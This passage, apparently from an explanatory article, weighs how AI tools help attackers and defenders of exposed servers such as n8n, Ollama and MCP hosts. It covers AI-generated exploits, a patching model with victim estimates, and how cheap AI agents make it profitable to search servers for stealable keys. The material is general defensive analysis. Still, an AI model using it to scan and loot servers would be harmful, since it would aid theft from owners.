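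AI also produces many exploits that don't work. Google warns of a flood of them, and defenders lose time checking each one. Attackers who download them lose time too, unless they have an AI agent that can test and repair the code.

### How far AI helps defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities, often with better information. A software maker can use AI to search its own code for flaws before an attacker does. An owner can use an agent to test whether a flaw is exploitable on a particular server, which a version number can't show. In the case of Ni8mare, many n8n owners could have learned from such a test that they had no vulnerable form. Owners can also use the free attack programs to run these tests.

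Defenders can also catch attackers who rely on AI. Google reported the flaw that the criminals' exploit targeted to the maker of the administration tool, which issued a fix. Anthropic used what it learned from the banned accounts to improve its detection of dangerous users. Google also says that current AI attack tools gain speed by giving up stealth, so they leave more traces than a careful human intruder, but it expects this weakness to change as the tools improve.

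Finding more flaws protects a server only once somebody installs the fixes. If AI helps software makers release twice as many fixes, owners who already struggle with updates will fall further behind. AI would be more useful for installing updates. For example, an agent could copy an n8n server, install the update on the copy, run every workflow and report which ones broke. An owner who now puts off updates for fear of disruption could then install them within days.

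AI could greatly reduce the number of victims by helping owners patch faster. In the model above, attacks that start after five hours and reach 10% of open hosts a day produce 85,800 victims when the half-life is 43 days. If AI helped owners cut the half-life to 10 days, there would be 58,200 victims. That reduction of 27,600 is over four times the number attackers gained by starting after five hours instead of five days. No published trial shows that AI speeds up patching this much, and it could not help with servers whose owners have forgotten them.

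#### Servers with little to steal

Most exposed servers may also hold little of value. An Ollama server may have only public models, and Wiz found no access to a sensitive system on nine in ten exposed MCP servers. A count of vulnerable hosts therefore exaggerates the likely losses, and attackers who have to inspect each server by hand may not bother with most of them.

AI weakens this protection because it makes inspection cheaper. Suppose one server in 20 holds keys worth $100 to a thief, so the average server is worth $5. Searching them all would lose money if a person's time costs $10 per server, but would make a profit if an AI agent costs $1 per server. These prices are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever valuable servers are rare and hard to recognise from outside.

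Attackers don't need AI for the simplest thefts, such as the 20-second one on VulnCheck's Langflow decoy. An AI agent would help more on a server full of company documents, because someone has to understand the documents to know what they are worth. Owners can reduce the damage from either kind of theft by giving each key a low spending limit and access to only the services it needs.
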